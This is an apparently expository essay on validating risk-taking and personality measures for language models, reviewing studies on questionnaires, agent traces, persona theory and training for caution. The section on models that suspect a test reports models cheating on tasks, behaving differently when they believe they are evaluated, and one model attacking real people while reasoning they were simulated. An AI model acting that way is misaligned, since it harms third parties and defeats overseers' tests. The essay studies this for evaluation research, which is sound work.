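Consistent caution in a test doesn't show how a model will behave as a coding agent. A model could take the sure amount under every wording, keep its rank across tasks and stay cautious under a mildly bold role, yet delete a folder without making a backup. Psychologists say a score has *predictive validity* if it predicts a separate measurement, which they call the *criterion*. For a caution score, the criterion could be how often a model backs up files before changing them.

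A weak correlation between score and criterion may only mean that one of them is noisy. The highest correlation a tester can expect to observe is

√(reliability of the score × reliability of the criterion),

where a reliability of 0 means pure noise and 1 means none. If the score is perfectly reliable and the criterion has a reliability of 0.49, the limit is 0.7. A study that reports no link therefore has to show that its criterion was good enough to reveal one.

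### Questionnaires written for people

Before Yang and colleagues found this mismatch in *ActTraitBench*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) had reported a similar one in *The Personality Illusion*. They gave 12 post-trained models a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-control, then set them tasks from psychology. In the risk task, a model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them. Another task checked whether a model would drop its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed. They used research on people to predict how each trait should relate to behavior, such as more risk-taking with more extraversion.

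Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the same direction as in humans, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some larger models did better. GPT-4o matched the human direction on 68% of links and Qwen3 235B on 82%, but only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance.

A questionnaire can predict a model's behavior even if the relationship runs in the opposite direction from the one seen in humans. If a model turned over fewer cards whenever it described itself as more extraverted, the questionnaire would predict its play well and still fail this test. Han and colleagues also fitted a separate regression for each model and task, so the scores they compared came from one model under different system prompts, temperatures and repeated runs. That design is poorly suited to finding out whether the more extraverted of two models takes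 more risks, which requires comparing models.

### A questionnaire written for language models

When self-reports fail to predict a model's conduct, the questionnaire may be at fault. An item about enjoying parties doesn't describe anything an assistant does, so the answer might predict nothing even if models can describe their own conduct accurately. Contreras wrote a questionnaire about assistants' own conduct to test this explanation. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each of its 300 items 30 times, in a new conversation each time.

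Of the 300 items, 240 used a five-point rating and 60 offered a choice of actions in a scenario. Contreras ran a statistical analysis of the 240 on half of the runs and found five scales, with 100 items in total. Repeating the analysis on the other half produced the same five scales.

To compare the models' self-descriptions with their behavior, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests and collected five replies to each from every model, or 2,500 in all. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies, and three language models rated all of them. The table shows how closely the self-descriptions matched the human ratings.

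| Scale | What a high score means | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and structures answers | 0.18 |
| Deference | Stays within the request and withholds judgement | −0.10 |
| Guardedness | Is cautious and refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 |
| Boldness | Is original, confident and opinionated | 0.10 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 |

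The average is 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The people and the language models agreed with each other much better, averaging 0.51, so the replies contained differences that a good self-report could have predicted.

Guardedness is the most informative case because its human ratings were the most reliable, at 0.62. Given that reliability, and because the questionnaire scores hardly varied between runs, the scores and ratings could have correlated at up to about 0.78. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

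The evidence that verbosity is an exception is weak. Its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and models' self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words they wrote.

These results make it unlikely that the gap comes from using questionnaires written for humans. The new items described conduct that raters could see in the replies, and the models' answers still predicted little of it. The rating scale could still be a cause. The 60 scenario items, which asked models to choose an action, covered the same subjects as the rated items, but the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07.

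The sample limits what the study can establish about any one scale. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. Guardedness is also mostly about refusing requests, which isn't the same as avoiding risk.

The choice of raters affected one result considerably. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with language models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A tester who used only language models as judges would have concluded that the responsiveness scale worked reasonably well. The difference between the two correlations is barely significant, but checking a sample of the automatic ratings against people's takes little work and could keep a tester from validating the wrong scale.

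### Traits in the records of agents at work

A tester can also start with records of a model's work and look for tendencies there. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) gathered 345,667 published records of agents doing benchmark tasks, including software engineering and research. A record contains the model's reasoning, messages and commands at each step. They removed unsuitable records and kept at most 30 for each combination of model, task and *harness* (the software that connects a model to its tools), which left 27,803 records from 80 models.

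They described each record with 318 features. For 211 of these, a language model labelled what the agent was doing at each step, and the researchers calculated figures such as how often planning followed an evaluation. The other 107 came from word counts. Zhao and colleagues then subtracted the average effect of each task and harness, and kept a feature only if it passed three tests:

- **Stability.** They split the records for each model and task into random halves. The two sets of averages had to correlate at 0.7 or more, after a correction for halving the data.
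- **Consistency.** Models that scored high in one kind of task had to score high in others, with an average correlation of at least 0.3.
- **Discriminability.** Differences between models had to account for at least 10% of the variation among individual records.

Of the 318 features, 179 passed the test of stability, 118 of those were also consistent, and 79 passed all three tests.

The thresholds are fairly low. A correlation of 0.3 between tasks leaves plenty of room for models to change places. If a feature only just reaches the 10% threshold, a single record is weak evidence of what the model is like, but averaging many records helps. For 30 independent records, the reliability of the average is

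(30 × 0.10) / (1 + 29 × 0.10) = 0.77.

Zhao and colleagues reduced the 79 features to six traits, two from actions and four from word use:

- *Planful* agents state what they will do next at almost every step.
- *Deliberate* agents analyse what they have just observed before they act.
- *Talkative* agents write full sentences, while agents low on this trait write terse notes.
- *Responsible* agents use words such as "we", "you" and "please".
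- *Energetic* agents narrate their own checking, with phrases like "let me check".
- *Absolutist* agents use many words such as "never" and "always".

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the most planful models, while GPT-5.1 was among the least planful because it tended to plan once and then run long batches of commands.

The six traits had almost no relationship to the models' Big Five self-reports. The correlations averaged 0.11 in absolute value, while Zhao and colleagues put the figure for people at about 0.30 when a trait and a behavior match. The p-values imply a comparison of about 65 models. With that many models, unrelated scores would give an average of about 0.10, so the self-reports may contain no information about these traits.

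Some of the gap may come from loosely matched traits. Zhao and colleagues pair "energetic" with extraversion and find a correlation of 0.07, but there is no strong reason to expect a model that calls itself outgoing to write "let me check" more often. They pair "responsible" with agreeableness, but it measures how cooperatively the agent writes, not whether it did its job responsibly. "Planful" and "deliberate" are better criteria because they describe what an agent does.

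The records also do not show how models behave by default, because harnesses and benchmarks supply their own instructions. Subtracting a harness's average effect does not correct for instructions that affect some models more than others. Planfulness also correlated with task success at 0.38, so it may partly reflect skill.

### Predicting decisions from other decisions

None of the six traits measures appetite for risk. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) came closer by studying medical decisions under uncertainty. It tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at two reasoning settings on simplified cases of heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. For each case, a model estimated the probability of illness and, in a separate prompt, diagnosed the illness, ruled it out or deferred the decision.

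If p is the probability of illness, the expected costs of the three choices are

diagnose: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
rule out: p × cost of a missed illness
defer: cost of deferring.

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. When the probability of illness is 0.1, ruling it out has the lowest expected penalty, 0.4. When the probability is 0.3, deferring is best, because the expected penalty is 0.7 for diagnosing and 1.2 for ruling out. When it is 0.6, diagnosing is best, with an expected penalty of 0.4.

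Yamin and colleagues inferred the costs that best explained each model's choices, and also asked the models to state the costs directly. The inferred costs matched 61% to 82% of the actual decisions, while the stated costs matched 24% to 60%. Picking one of three options at random would match 33%. For GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting, the stated costs matched only 24% of decisions when it gave general costs and 28% when it gave costs for a specific case, both worse than picking at random.

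This is good evidence against relying on stated priorities, but weaker evidence that the inferred ones predict behavior. Yamin and colleagues tested the inferred costs on the same decisions used to infer them, which gives those costs an advantage. Some models also deferred almost every time under the standard prompt. A rule of always deferring would match almost all of such a model's decisions but wouldn't show much about how it weighs a false alarm against a missed illness.

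In another experiment, Yamin and colleagues used the inferred costs to predict how much each set of decisions would improve if they told the models which costs to use. The predicted and actual improvements correlated at 0.56. A similar prediction failed when they instead gave the models the correct probability of illness (the correlation was −0.26). Adding a probability to the prompt made the models act as if deferring had a higher cost, so the costs inferred under the original prompt no longer applied.

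A tester can remove the unfair advantage by estimating the costs from half the cases and predicting the decisions in the other half. Predicting decisions about a different illness would be a harder and more informative test.

### When the criterion is a win rate

He and colleagues compared models' scores on their questionnaire about compliance and persuasion with results in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. Every model averaged at least 86.0 on a scale from 0 (fully compliant) to 100 (fully persuasive), so even the models the researchers call compliant gave mostly persuasive answers. The researchers used twelve language models to write 60 of the 70 questions and then tested several of the same models, which may have favored answers that resemble their own writing.

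In each game, two of the eight players are werewolves, who know each other and kill another player at night. By day, everyone discusses who the werewolves might be and votes to remove someone. Each model played 72 games, 24 with each of three random seeds. The more persuasive models won 40% to 51% of their games and the more compliant ones won 54% to 57%, so the best persuasive model won two fewer games than the worst compliant one (37 and 39). A win rate over 72 games has a standard error of about 6 percentage points from chance alone.

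Win rates measure the outcome of games rather than a tendency to comply, and playing more games would only make them more precise. A player's result depends on its teammates and its assigned side. When He and colleagues fixed the roles in six different arrangements, the side without werewolves won between 55% and 90% of games. The more compliant models also identified other players' roles more accurately, at 44% to 53% compared with 35% to 42% for the less compliant models, so they may have won because they reasoned better. Each model also plays a role under instruction, and a werewolf has to deceive the others whatever its default tendency.

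The votes would provide a more direct criterion. A tester could measure compliance by counting how often a player drops its own suspect and votes for someone another player has accused, and persuasiveness by counting how often others adopt the player's suspect. If the questionnaire predicted those counts, the tester could then ask whether either tendency helps a team win.

### Choosing a criterion for risk

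The same distinction between conduct and outcomes applies to risk. A bold trading agent can make money in a good month, so the share of its funds it puts into one asset is a better criterion than its profit.

None of these studies tested whether an agent's choices in a role-free gamble predict how it handles risk at work. Records like those Zhao and colleagues used could provide the conduct to compare those choices with. A tester might count how often an agent overwrites a file without backing it up, as a share of the occasions when it could have made a backup. Occasions when the harness made the backup automatically should not count, because the agent had no choice. The tester should separately check whether each model knows how to make a backup, since an agent that doesn't know how may look reckless.

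The score also has to vary between models, because identical scores, like those of several recent models on the token gamble, can't predict differences in conduct. A tester would do better to use larger stakes, where recent models differed more, or a set of scenarios.

Comparing only two models provides little evidence that the score predicts conduct, because a worthless score would still put them in the right order half of the time. Suppose the model that scored as more cautious skips the backup on 20 of 200 occasions and the other skips it on 50 of 200. The difference is 15 percentage points with a standard error of about 4, so it is probably real, but the score could have matched it by chance. The tester needs to predict the order of many models, and should write down the predictions before looking at the records.

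### Models that suspect a test

A score can also fail to predict conduct because the model treats a test differently from ordinary work. These differences may be getting harder to detect. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

Reading the transcripts isn't enough to identify the runs in which a model recognized the test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Removing only the runs in which a model mentions a test would leave most of the affected runs in the data.

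Recognising a test does not necessarily change a model's choices. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, the opposite of what one would expect if they were trying to look good. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Describing what the evaluation measured did make a difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the agent's performance in opposite directions. A model's behaviour may therefore depend more on what it thinks a test measures than on whether it knows it is being tested.

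A small experiment fits this explanation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum user peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Besides telling the models that they were being tested, the line hinted at what the benchmark measures. The experiment took a few days and used one environment, and peralice calls the results tentative.

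The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term *evaluation invariance* for a model behaving the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2 connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. As cheema points out, that figure does not show in which direction the awareness changed the choices, or by how much.

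People almost never offer an assistant a gamble for worthless tokens, so a tester should assume that a capable model will recognise the gamble as artificial. Disguising the prompt may not prevent this, so it is more useful to test whether the model's guess about the purpose changes the result. The tester can run the gamble as it stands, then with each of three added sentences: that this is an evaluation, that it measures attitudes to risk, or that it measures arithmetic. If the certainty equivalent stays at 7.5 tokens in all four versions, guesses about the purpose probably don't explain the caution. If it rises to 9.5 when the prompt mentions arithmetic, the original 7.5 may partly reflect the model's guess about what the tester wanted.

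A model's choices still have some value as evidence when it suspects it is being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such conduct as important evidence of a failure even when the model believes it is in a simulation.

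When measuring risk-taking, a model's bold and cautious choices deserve different weight if it suspects a test. A model that takes a dangerous risk because it thinks the situation isn't real could make the same mistake in real use. If it is cautious while it suspects a test, the caution may disappear once it believes nobody is checking.

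## Where the default comes from, and whether it is also a role

When a tester deletes "You are a daring investor" from a prompt, the model still answers as a helpful assistant, because post-training taught it to. If that assistant is also a role, a task without role-play instructions measures how the model decides in that role. A cautious result would then describe the model only as it plays the assistant, just as a bold result under the deleted prompt would describe it only as it plays the investor.

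### The argument that the assistant is a character

Shanahan and colleagues made an early version of this argument in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They compare a chat assistant to an improvising actor, because the model does not commit to one part in advance. Many characters would fit the conversation so far, and the model keeps a probability distribution over them, which they call a "superposition of simulacra".

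Suppose that 60% of this distribution consists of cautious characters, who gamble 10% of the time, and 40% of bold ones, who gamble 80% of the time. Across separate conversations, the model will gamble in

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 80% = 38%

of runs. A single settled chooser with a mild dislike of gambling could produce the same figure. The two cases come apart only within a conversation. Once the model has gambled, the probability that a bold character is answering rises to 0.32/0.38, or 84%, and the probability of a second gamble rises to 69%. For the settled chooser it stays at 38%. A tester could look for that rise, but finding it wouldn't prove much, since models also match their later answers to their earlier ones. Finding no rise would be better evidence, and it would favor the settled chooser.

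Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) have since proposed, in *The Persona Selection Model*, that post-training does settle the model on one character. The model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and post-training then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. In their account, a user talks to something like a character in a story that the model is writing.

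Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version of the post, reports that Claude once told Anthropic employees it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. This odd behavior fits the account, because a character drawn from human writing might well say that. But any system that imitates human writing might say it too, whether or not it has settled on a character, so the anecdote is weak evidence for the theory's more specific claim.

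### Why the default still matters if it is a role

A tester can accept all of this and still defend the measurement, because the assistant is present in nearly every conversation people have with these models. Someone who asks for advice about savings needs to know how the assistant treats risk, and it matters little to them that the same network could also play a gambler. The assistant also can't be removed by deleting a line of the prompt, as the investor can.

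This reply works well for claims about ordinary use. It is less convincing for cases where the model drops the character, for example under a hostile prompt, because the same weights can still produce other characters. It also fails for a product whose developer has rewritten the character in a system prompt. So the argument about roles hardly changes how a tester should run the gamble, but it limits what the result can describe.

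It also raises a question that experiments can address. If post-training created the assistant's caution, the base model should lack it.

### Base models and their assistants

Researchers testing a base model have to write the prompt so that a choice is its natural continuation. The choice then reflects all the writers who might have produced that text, so a middling score may be an average of many different characters rather than the score of a single moderate character.

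In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave a 13-question investor questionnaire to two base models and their assistant versions, under neutral, aggressive and cautious prompts. Higher scores mean more willingness to take risks. They also had the models choose between lotteries, then fitted many formulas for how a chooser might value money. The last column shows how often the best formula predicted choices it had not been fitted to.

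| Model | Neutral | Aggressive | Cautious | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, assistant | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 | 83% |

Under the neutral prompt, both assistants scored a little lower than their base models, but all four scores fell in the questionnaire's "average" band. The larger change was in the gap between the aggressive and cautious scores, which grew from 10 points to 27 for Llama and from 20 to 29 for Qwen. In these pairs, post-training shifted the default slightly and made the models much better at taking on a different attitude.

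The assistants' lottery choices were also easier to predict than the base models'. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because base models follow a more complicated decision rule. A simpler explanation is that base models choose partly at random or by the letter labelling each option, so no formula based on the payoffs could predict their choices well.

The paper's abstract also draws a contrast with models trained by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare answers and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. But the other two models in its tables are a Qwen model specialised for mathematics and a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek R1. A comparison with these models can't isolate the effect of human feedback on risk-taking.

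A second comparison uses a much older puzzle. In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The average payoff is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which has no limit, yet people will pay only a small amount to play. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models for the most they would pay. At a temperature of 0.7, the median was $10, which looks like human caution.

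But when Huang and colleagues stopped the game after 20 tosses, its average payoff became $21, and 26 of the 28 models bid about that much. The shortened game can never pay more than the full one. Since half of the models had bid $10 or less for the full game, at least 12 must have bid more for the shortened game than for the full one. A consistent dislike of risk can't explain that. The models seem to have calculated the average payoff when there was one, and otherwise given the kind of number people usually give.

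Huang and colleagues also compared three Qwen models before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. Across variants of the game and prompt, bids fell in 25 of 48 comparisons, rose in 5 and stayed the same in 18. They then classified how each model's bids responded to changes in the game, and the class was the same before and after tuning in 30 of 42 cases. This suggests that tuning lowers bids more readily than it changes how a model arrives at them.

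This evidence is weaker than it looks from the counts, because they all come from three pairs of models. The third pair may not be a proper comparison, because its supposed base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has probably already been through post-training. Its name lacks the "Base" that appears in the names of the other two base models.

Adding "Imagine you are a human" to the prompt left 86 of 140 bids unchanged, lowered 32 and raised 22. If the bids depended mainly on the assistant character, replacing it with a human one should have changed more of them. But the instruction is vague, and a human could also calculate an average to choose a bid.

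### Training that makes a model more cautious

Researchers can also change a model's training and see how its choices change. Ouyang and colleagues did this after finding that, among their 50 models, those with better safety rankings tended to be more risk-averse. The link was weak, with safety rank accounting for about 9% of the variation in risk rank on two of the tasks. They trained five assistants on 178 short examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers.

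The effect was largest in Mistral 7B. When offered $10 and the chance to bet any part of it, the original model bet $5.65 on average and the retrained model bet $1.05. When told to be risk-loving, the original model bet $8.16 and the retrained model bet nothing. Across all five models, Ouyang and colleagues estimate that a 10% rise in a model's score on ethics questions lowers its risk-taking by 2% to 8%.

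Training clearly changed Mistral's answers, but whether it made the model averse to risk is less clear. A model that bets nothing whether it is told to love risk, ignore it or avoid it may just be declining to bet. The training examples included refusals of harmful requests, and some models became more reluctant to state a risk level afterwards. Mistral's score on a sentiment test also fell from 70% to 17%, which suggests that the training affected more than its attitude to risk. Retraining another copy on unrelated questions would show how much of the change any small amount of training produces.

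The bet's payoff is ambiguous. The bet offers a 33% chance to "win two and a half times the amount you bet" and a 67% chance to lose the stake. If the winner also gets the stake back, the average gain is 15.5 cents per dollar bet. If the winnings include the stake, the average loss is 17.5 cents per dollar, and a risk-neutral model should bet nothing.

The overall estimate also rests on only five models, however many times each one answered. GPT-4o barely changed, having already answered more than 90% of the ethics questions correctly. All five were already assistants before the experiment, including the Mistral model that the paper calls a base model. The study therefore shows only what a little extra training can do to an assistant. It remains plausible that companies' own safety training makes released models cautious, but the study doesn't show this.

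In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a model directly to be cautious. They were interested in safety, because a risk-averse AI with bad aims might accept a modest reward for cooperating with people rather than risk rebelling. They trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with small prizes, then tested it on gambles with astronomically large ones. The share of safe choices rose from 2% to about 70% after training on worked answers, to 52% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and to 39% when they added a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity.

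Caution learned on small prizes therefore partly carried over to stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger, but the questions kept the same form and only the numbers grew. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* applied the same kinds of training to four newer models and changed the form. In some versions the decision was buried in a longer piece of work, and in others the model had to act through a software tool or read the odds as words such as "likely". Two Qwen models trained on gambles then made the intended choice only about half the time. Without a menu of options, models trained on gambles often put the whole budget on the risky option. Two Gemma models did much better after the same training, so how well a trained tendency carries over depends on the model as well as on how much the task differs from the training.

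### Turning a role into a default

The main experiment in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* best illustrates the objection that a default is only another role. The researchers wrote a first-person character description that included the line "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". They put it in the system prompt of one copy of a model, the teacher. A second copy, the student, answered open-ended questions about decisions without seeing the description. Training then moved the probabilities the student gave to its own words closer to the teacher's.

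Where this worked, the student became risk-averse even with an empty system prompt. The description that served as a role-play instruction for the teacher was the origin of the student's default. A tester who gave the student a gamble without assigning it a role would correctly report a cautious default, but could not tell from the answers that it began as a role.

All four models played the character when the prompt described it, but they differed in how far training made it their default. On the standard gambles, both Gemma students came close to their teachers, while the Qwen students improved much less. How well a model plays a role is therefore a poor guide to how well training will make that role its default.

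In all four models, describing the character with statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", produced more of the intended choices than giving rules for specific situations. The paper explains this with the persona selection model, in which a statement of identity specifies what sort of character the model is, while a rule applies only where its conditions hold. The result fits that theory, but identity statements might also work better simply because they are shorter and cover more cases.

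Training one tendency also changed others. In all four models, the students showed a stronger preference for immediate reward, which the training did not target. A change in caution between two releases of a model may therefore come from training aimed at something else.

### Reading a trait from internal activity

If training stores the default in the weights, a tester might hope to measure it inside the model instead of relying on the model's answers. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns in these numbers that control character traits, and Ma and colleagues used such patterns to build a personality test. For a trait such as extraversion, the method works as follows.

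1. Write an instruction to answer as a very outgoing persona, another to answer as a very reserved one, and a neutral prompt.
2. Under each of the three, have the model answer open-ended questions, such as how it would spend a free evening.
3. Have another model, GPT-4.1 mini, rate the outgoing and reserved answers for extraversion from 0 to 100. Call the averages s_high and s_low. The neutral answers get no rating.
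4. Average the activations over the answers in each condition, which gives three lists of numbers: h_high, h_low and h_neutral.
5. Find how far the neutral list lies along the line from the reserved list to the outgoing one. With the dot meaning "multiply matching entries and add them up", the position is c = (h_neutral − h_low) · (h_high − h_low) / |h_high − h_low|², cut off at 0 and 1.
6. Calculate the score as s_low + c × (s_high − s_low).

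For Qwen2.5-7B, the reserved answers averaged 15.0 and the outgoing ones 75.5. The neutral answers scored 42.9, about 46% of the way from the reserved average to the outgoing one.

Ma and colleagues repeated this method and three others, each with ten sets of questions. The questionnaires used paraphrases of the same items, while the open-ended methods used different questions about the same trait. The table gives the standard deviation of the scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. For "Rated answers", GPT-4.1 mini rated free answers directly.

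| Model and trait | 50-item questionnaire | 120-item questionnaire | Rated answers | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, extraversion | 10.5 | 12.8 | 15.3 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, neuroticism | 18.1 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, extraversion | 9.8 | 7.1 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, neuroticism | 10.4 | 8.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 |

Some of the large gain in wording stability follows from how the score is calculated. The score can't fall outside the range between s_low and s_high, and for some traits that range is narrow. Qwen2.5-7B's answers averaged 80.5 for agreeableness even when it was told to be disagreeable, and 98.5 when it was told to be agreeable. Its score was 93.4, but it could only have fallen within those 18 points.

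In the same example, the score depends on how well the model plays a role. Suppose another model's neutral answers lay at the same point on the line, but it was better at playing a disagreeable character and averaged 20 in that role. Its score would be 76, and the tester would report a less agreeable default, although the two models differed only in their acting ability.

Every version of the method still needs prompts that describe the traits, with two role-play instructions for each trait. These instructions define the scale on which the method places the default. The scores stayed about as steady when Ma and colleagues reworded the instructions, so the exact phrasing is less of a concern. The method also requires access to a model's activations, which people outside the company don't have for most commercial models.

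Stable scores can still be wrong. Direct ratings ranked Qwen2.5-7B highest for extraversion, Llama 3 8B second and Mistral 7B last, while the activation method reversed that order. Ma and colleagues report correlations of 0.85 to 0.99 between their scores and those from other methods, but they calculated these across the five traits within one model. Nearly any method that rates an assistant as agreeable and calm would do well on that test, and a high correlation doesn't show that two methods rank models alike. Kocielnik and colleagues also give reason to doubt that these patterns affect behavior, since they found that similar patterns shifted questionnaire answers but not play in risky games.

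The January preprint by Ma and colleagues used the phrase "intrinsic dispositions". The version published at the ACL conference in July replaced it with the more careful "protocol-conditioned behavioral bias", meaning a tendency that a model shows under a particular test procedure. The later phrase is a fair description of what the method measures.

For the gamble, a tester could avoid role-play by giving the model no role and using its activations when it takes the gamble and when it takes the sure amount as the two ends of the line. It would then be useful to test whether a model's position on that line predicts its choices in a different task.

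### Matching the claim to the evidence

People who call a model cautious may be making any of three claims, each needing different evidence: that its weights produce caution whichever character is answering, that its default character is cautious, or that one product is cautious with its current system prompt.

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The same lean under many characters, with and without the chat template | The weights produce the tendency, within the range of prompts tried |
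| A role-free task in the usual chat format, with no system prompt | The default character has the tendency |
| The same task run through a company's app | That product has the tendency, on that date |
| A base model and its assistant version | Post-training changed the tendency in that pair |
| One model before and after extra training, with identical prompts | That training changed the tendency |
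| Activations placed between two acted extremes | The default lies at that point between the model's own portrayals |

Mikaelson and colleagues found a certainty equivalent of 7.98 tokens when Claude Opus 5 gambled on a person's behalf. This is evidence that the default character of that release is cautious with small gambles, but it doesn't extend to the weights in general, because a different character might gamble freely. A brokerage whose trading assistant ran on Opus 5 with two pages of instructions about seeking returns couldn't use this result to predict how the assistant would behave. It would have to repeat the test with those instructions in place, and again whenever it edited them.
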